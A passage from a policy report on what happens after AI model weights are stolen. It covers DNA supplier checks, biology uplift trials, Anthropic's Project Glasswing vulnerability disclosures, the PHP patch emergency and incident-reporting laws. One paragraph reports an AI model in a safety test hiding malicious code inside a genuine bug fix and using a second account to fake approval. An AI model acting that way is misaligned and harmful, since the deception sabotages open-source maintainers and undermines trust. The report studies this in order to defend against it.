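AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on average in every task. Hong and colleagues later combined all the results in a statistical analysis and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three main tasks, the top of the range was 2.35. If AI multiplied the 6.6% success rate of the group without AI by 2.35,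 about 15 or 16 people in 100 would succeed.

The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people did that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. Outside experts were also too optimistic. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it.

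The conditions also differed from those of a real attack, some making the work easier and others making it harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to buy anything, so the trial left out the step that suppliers check. They did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. However, they had only eight weeks, could work only four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined person could take a year.

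The models' weakness in the lab was surprising because they did so well on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. One explanation is that hands-on work requires something that text can't convey. Participants in both halves of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

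Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), however, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice, particularly about which materials and methods to use for assembling DNA. Models from 2026 give more accurate answers. If bad advice caused many of the failures, a trial with today's models could turn out quite differently, even if the participants were just as clumsy.

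Nobody has published such a trial, so it would be a mistake to treat 5.2% as the success rate of a novice with a model stolen in late 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst case. IFP, whose coauthors' employer helped pay for the Hong trial, thinks it is more likely than not to be the last of its kind to find no effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a barrier, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on long experience in laboratories, not on a controlled test.

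The skill barrier and supplier checks can also fail together, because a trained microbiologist has the skill that novices lack and usually has the job title and publications that satisfy a supplier. The two barriers would do little to stop such a person, although a microbiologist needs less help from a model than a novice does.

### Other supplies, and customers that are states

Other kinds of supplies differ in who controls them and whether an attacker must get past those controls. Fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon, is the strongest case. Governments guard it closely, no shop sells it, and a stolen model can't replace it. Chemical precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, are harder to control because industry uses many of them in large quantities for ordinary products. International agreements restrict the most dangerous ones, but a seller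 often can't tell a harmful order from a normal one, whereas a DNA seller sometimes can. Checks on computing hardware would block a different step, running the model itself. Companies that sell or rent the chips needed for a large model could check their customers, but that wouldn't stop someone who already has enough chips or who uses somebody else's running copy.

All these checks work much less well against a state than against a private buyer. Customer checks depend on a respectable institution vouching for the order, and a government can vouch for its own laboratories. It can also make its own DNA, keep its own pathogen collections and train its own staff, so it may not need an outside supplier. If it does use one, the supplier reports suspicious orders to the authorities of its own country, who may have placed them. The most capable states are also the attackers most able to steal well-protected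 weights. Supplier checks are therefore most useful after a theft if private individuals start using a stolen copy, either because a state's copy leaks or because a less capable thief shares one.

### Putting the test results into the risk estimate

In the invented example, the external check stopped 60% of the people who reached it. In the 2023 test, the rate was only 2 in 38, or about 5%. At that rate, if there were no theft, the developer's safeguards would still block 95 of the 100 attackers, and nearly all of the remaining five would get past the supplier. After a theft, about 95 of the 100 would get past the supplier, up from 40 with the stronger check.

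That calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast of attacks. Most of those 95 people would fail in the laboratory if they did no better than the novices in 2025, and IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. But the calculation shows that a check can be unaffected by the theft and still be weak. Suppliers would go on doing exactly what they did before, and in 2023 they shipped the order almost every time. A weak check also increases the effect of the theft. Losing the weights lets 38 more people through with the 60% check, and 90 more with the 5% check.

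## Defenses held by the intended victims

An attacker who gets past the suppliers still faces the victim's own defenses. Hospitals patch their software, power companies watch their networks for intruders, and health agencies look for unusual outbreaks. These defenses don't depend on which model the attacker used, so they keep working after a theft. Their main weakness is speed. AI finds software flaws much faster than people fix them, and a new vaccine takes months, so success depends heavily on how early the defenders start.

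### Avoiding, defending and repairing

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes limiting what AI models can do or who can use them from adaptation, which means reducing the harm that a given ability causes once it has spread. The paper gives model theft as one reason not to rely on limits alone.

In their account, harm follows a chain. Someone uses a model to attempt an attack, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Avoidance makes people less able or less willing to try. Defense makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage from an attempt that has succeeded. Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to attacks on critical infrastructure, and it works for biological attacks too:

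| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements on catching attackers | Checks on DNA orders, criminal penalties |
| Defense | AI tools that find and fix flaws, shared warnings | Protective equipment, vaccination in advance |
| Remedy | Backup power, rehearsed repairs, compensation | Outbreak detection, treatments, new vaccines |

Remedies don't show up in the invented example, which counted successful attacks and ignored how bad each one was. A fuller estimate would be:

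expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × average harm per success

After a theft, 40 of the 100 attackers succeeded. If backup systems halved the average damage, total harm would fall as much as if 20 of those 40 attackers had failed. For a contagious disease, the average can hide the main danger, because one successful attack could do more harm than all the others combined.

### How long defenders have to prepare

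In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that defenders should use the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its spread to attackers. She calls this time an adaptation buffer, and the UK AI Security Institute calls it preparation time.

Toner points out that the best model at any moment is very expensive to train, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government that wanted to keep a particular AI ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone would have to watch more and more people, who would need less and less equipment. She thinks this would become both invasive and ineffective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation,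 and was enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium.

Toner does support limited delays, because they give defenders longer to prepare. Weight security is one such delay, and a theft can end it without warning. A simple calculation shows how much that matters:

days exposed = days defenders need − head start

Suppose defenders take 30 days to check and report a software flaw, 14 days to write a patch, and 60 days to install it on most machines. The 14 days is Anthropic's average for serious flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, and the other numbers are invented. The defenders need 104 days in total. If attackers get an equally good model after 180 days, the defenders finish with 76 days to spare. If a thief shares the defenders' own model after 20 days, the flaw stays open to attack for 84 days.

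Some head starts have been very short. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the calculation above, two weeks would cover only the writing of the patch. Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint call to action in June. He took it to mean that they no longer thought anyone could keep strong hacking abilities from malicious users.

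Toner admits that her approach may fail if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking, or if infrastructure companies are too slow to change. She still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access forever. If the weights have already been stolen, preparing is the only one of those two options left.

### Project Glasswing

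A hacker needs no controlled material, so almost all the protection has to come from the targets and the people who write their software.

The largest attempt to use a head start in this way is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic kept its model Mythos Preview from the public and let the partners use it to search their own code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers.

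According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In wolfSSL, encryption software that runs on billions of devices, Mythos Preview built an attack that would have let someone set up a convincing fake bank website. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw it exploited.

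Fixing has gone much more slowly than finding. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software on a disclosure dashboard, and the numbers shrink at each step:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
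| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

By November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, they had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because maintainers were still early in their 90-day response period. Timing is a weaker explanation for the low rate in November, although many of the reports were recent. Anthropic's other explanation, that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down, still applies.

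Companies can move faster when they fix their own code, because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report first. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, gives a harsher account. VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. The dashboard gives 629, and neither source explains the difference. VulnCheck also looked at 34 published reports to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. These came from a newer Anthropic service that sends findings without human review. The maintainers rejected 19, rated six as minor and had yet to judge the other nine. In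 *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust its figures without releasing the details.

VulnCheck also tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic has exaggerated the danger. That reading is plausible, but a successful defense would also leave few flaws exploited, since Glasswing aims to fix them before attackers use them. Attackers also never exploit most known flaws, whoever finds them, so the low number doesn't measure how much harm Glasswing prevented.

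The backlog of unfixed flaws would matter more after a theft, because someone who stole the model that found them could run it on the same code and would probably find many of them again. In early November, more than 4,400 reported flaws had no known fix, and Anthropic had confirmed others that it had not yet had time to report.

Different models already find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates, up from two in September, and suspects that other people found many of those flaws while the reports waited. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery as a reason for cutting the time the company allows before publishing a flaw. From January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90. Anthropic will make exceptions for software that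 is hard to update, such as software that runs critical infrastructure.

A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, but if they miss it, attackers learn about an unfixed flaw. Anthropic tries to reduce that risk by including a suggested patch with its reports where it can. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, it also reorganized its access programs for defenders into three tiers in October. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to shift its help from finding flaws toward disclosing them, fixing them and deploying patches, which is where the delays are.

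### The gap between a fix and its installation

Attackers can exploit a flaw until the people who run the software install the fix. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure installation, and some of the 629 fixed flaws may still be open on many machines.

Publishing a fix can even help an attacker. Open-source developers often add the fix to their public code before they send users an update, so anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this in the Firefox experiment mentioned earlier, and *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attack required only one click from the victim. An attacker with a stronger stolen model would presumably find it no harder.

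Developers can release updates sooner after a fix becomes public, and users can turn on automatic updates. Hospitals and factories have a harder choice, because an untested update may stop a machine they depend on.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, website owners had to make this kind of choice quickly. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

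Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This defense is crude because it also keeps out ordinary visitors, but it works against unpatched flaws and doesn't require knowing who might attack or with which model.

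By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). So attackers had working methods within five days and were looking for targets.

The response may have worked, but the flaws may also have been hard to exploit on ordinary servers, and intruders who got in quietly may have waited before doing any damage. Five days is a short time to judge by. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) mentioned recent cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere in late November, but did not link them to PHP.

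Defenders in this emergency also had advantages that they might lack after a model is stolen. The researchers who found the flaws told PHP's developers, who could prepare a fix. The leak then gave website owners a reason to act. A thief who used a private copy of a model to find similar flaws would tell nobody, and defenders might learn of the flaws only after break-ins began.

### Defenses that don't wait for a patch

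Some defenses limit what an attacker can do with a flaw nobody has found yet. Anthropic recommends three long-established measures: secure default settings, multi-factor authentication (which requires something besides a password), and detailed logs that help staff notice and trace an intrusion. If a system also requires a hardware key, an attacker who uses a stolen model to steal a password still can't log in with the password alone.

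Another approach is to remove code that attackers could reach but few users need, since removed code needs no patches. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Anthropic had Claude look for such code in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works". But companies are also adding new code. Matthews reported that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other computer systems, and that many were still unfixed.

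Patching doesn't help when an attacker persuades someone to install malicious code. In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards and with internet access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to make the change look approved. The defense against this is a maintainer who reads the change carefully, but Glasswing has been sending maintainers large numbers of reports.

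There is still little good data on how well detection works against a strong model. AISI tests models on simulated company networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations. But AISI notes that they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Completing one shows that a model can break into a network nobody is watching, but not whether a good security team would catch the same attack at an early step.

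### Outbreaks

A health agency can't protect people in advance as fully as a company can by patching software, though it can come close for some known threats. The United States stockpiles enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and antibiotics can treat people exposed to anthrax if given soon enough. For a new or altered virus, the agency has to detect the outbreak, slow its spread and wait for a vaccine or treatment.

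Detecting an outbreak early matters because infections multiply. If cases double every five days and nothing slows them, an agency that detects the outbreak 15 days sooner faces one eighth as many cases. Most routine tests detect one particular pathogen, so they can miss a new one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or from a sick patient, which can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. This costs more, and few places do it routinely.

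COVID-19 is the best-documented test of the later steps. Scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, on December 2. That was much faster than for earlier vaccines, but too late for the people who died that year. In 2021, the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready for authorization within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. If cases doubled every five days, they would double 20 times in 100 days, turning one case into about a million. Even if a vaccine met the goal, countries would need masks, isolation and treatments to hold the disease back in the meantime.

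In March 2020, US health officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a full-blown pandemic. In August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can redesign an mRNA vaccine quickly once they have a new virus's genome, so these cuts affected one of the faster responses to an unfamiliar pathogen. The mask shortage and the vaccine cuts give little reason to count on public health defenses to make up for the theft of a model's weights.

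Toner's biosecurity suggestions match these weaknesses: wider disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, factories that can scale up vaccine production, and treatments that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers the list as a sketch. All four would also help in a natural pandemic, so the spending wouldn't be wasted even if nobody ever stole a model.

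### Whether biology is harder to defend than software

Google argues that defenses against some biological and chemical threats are harder to build than defenses against hacking. Anthropic seems to agree, though this is partly an inference from its priorities. Two of the four categories of catastrophic risk in its February risk report cover chemical and biological weapons, and none covers hacking. That may reflect how many people a pandemic could kill as much as how hard a pandemic is to stop. Anthropic also expects AI to make important software far more secure eventually, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they fix them.

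There are good reasons to think that intended victims can defend themselves better against cyberattacks than against pandemics. Once a company has written a patch, it can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people, some of whom will refuse it. Software makers can also find and fix flaws in their code before an attack, whereas nobody can redesign the human immune system. If a defense fails, a company can often restore its data from a backup, but deaths from a pandemic are irreversible.

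Some defenses against biological attacks work even if the defender doesn't know the pathogen. A well-fitted respirator filters an engineered virus as well as a natural one, and cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of most airborne diseases. A country could buy respirators and air-cleaning equipment before any attack, and an attacker with a stolen model would find it much harder to design around a physical filter than around a single vaccine. Biological attackers also have to do slow physical work, which gives suppliers and the police chances to stop them that they wouldn't have with a hacker.

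The comparison also tends to make software look easier to defend than it is. A patch is easy to copy, but the Glasswing numbers show how long it takes to write one and get it accepted, and some industrial equipment runs for decades without updates. Defending against a biological attack still looks harder once an outbreak has begun. Before then, the difference depends largely on what governments have bought and prepared, and stockpiled respirators would help more than a plan to order them.

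### What a developer can do after a theft

A developer that discovers a theft knows more than anyone else about the stolen model. It can warn governments and likely targets, describe what the model can do, and help defenders use the same model.

A useful warning about stolen weights would describe what the model can do without its safeguards, since many published results come from tests with the safeguards on. It would also include how much hardware the model needs, whether the thief took the software or documents needed to run it, and which kinds of attack the model is best at. In response, a hospital might install pending security updates and assign more staff to monitor security alerts. A DNA supplier might ask unfamiliar customers for more verification for a few months.

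If the developer has already used the model to search for software flaws, it has a list of weaknesses the thief is likely to find. After a theft, it could report to maintainers every flaw it had confirmed but not yet reported. Anthropic already cuts its disclosure deadline to seven days for any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, but a theft alone wouldn't show that a flaw was being exploited. Thousands of reports at once would swamp the maintainers, so the developer would have to start with the flaws that are easiest to exploit in the most important software.

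Giving defenders the same model would help them find the flaws the developer had missed. Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview on a large scale within weeks, which suggests that this can happen quickly. It works better if the developer has chosen and vetted the defenders beforehand. Defenders would still have to fix every serious flaw and get the fixes installed, while an attacker needs only one that is still open. But a company has its own source code and knows how its network fits together, which an outsider has to discover.

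A developer or government might react to a theft by suspending the model, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 for a different reason. Defenders would then lose access to the model, while the thief could keep running the stolen copy.

There are also reasons to keep a warning private at first. Other criminals learn from a public announcement that a copy exists, and the thief may learn that investigators are close. But secrecy has drawbacks too, and a company worried about its reputation may keep quiet for longer than an investigation requires.

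### Who has to be told

The law doesn't leave the decision entirely to the developer. Three sets of rules could require a report:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State emergency office, or another suitable authority in the urgent case |
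| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | A serious security breach, including theft of weights | 5 days after the company becomes aware of it | EU AI Office |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission rule from 2023 | A cyber incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it does | The public |

Under the California rule's definition, a developer doesn't have to report a theft it discovers before anyone has been hurt, although this is when a warning would do the most good. The European code covers the theft itself, but applies only to companies that sign it. The securities rule applies to companies with publicly traded shares, which have included Anthropic since November 2026. It exists to protect investors, and a company can delay its announcement if the US attorney general finds that publicity would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

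None of the three requires a developer to warn hospitals, software maintainers, DNA suppliers or health agencies, or to give them access to the model. Officials who receive a report could pass the warning on, but it might reach the people who need it late or without the technical details. Anthropic's June proposal for AI rules would treat the copying of weights as a reportable incident before any harm occurs, which would close the gap in California's definition. A rule requiring developers to warn likely targets would have to identify them, and for a general-purpose model that could be almost anyone. A workable version might name a few organizations in advance, such as national cybersecurity agencies and the bodies that coordinate DNA screening, and make them responsible for warning everyone else.
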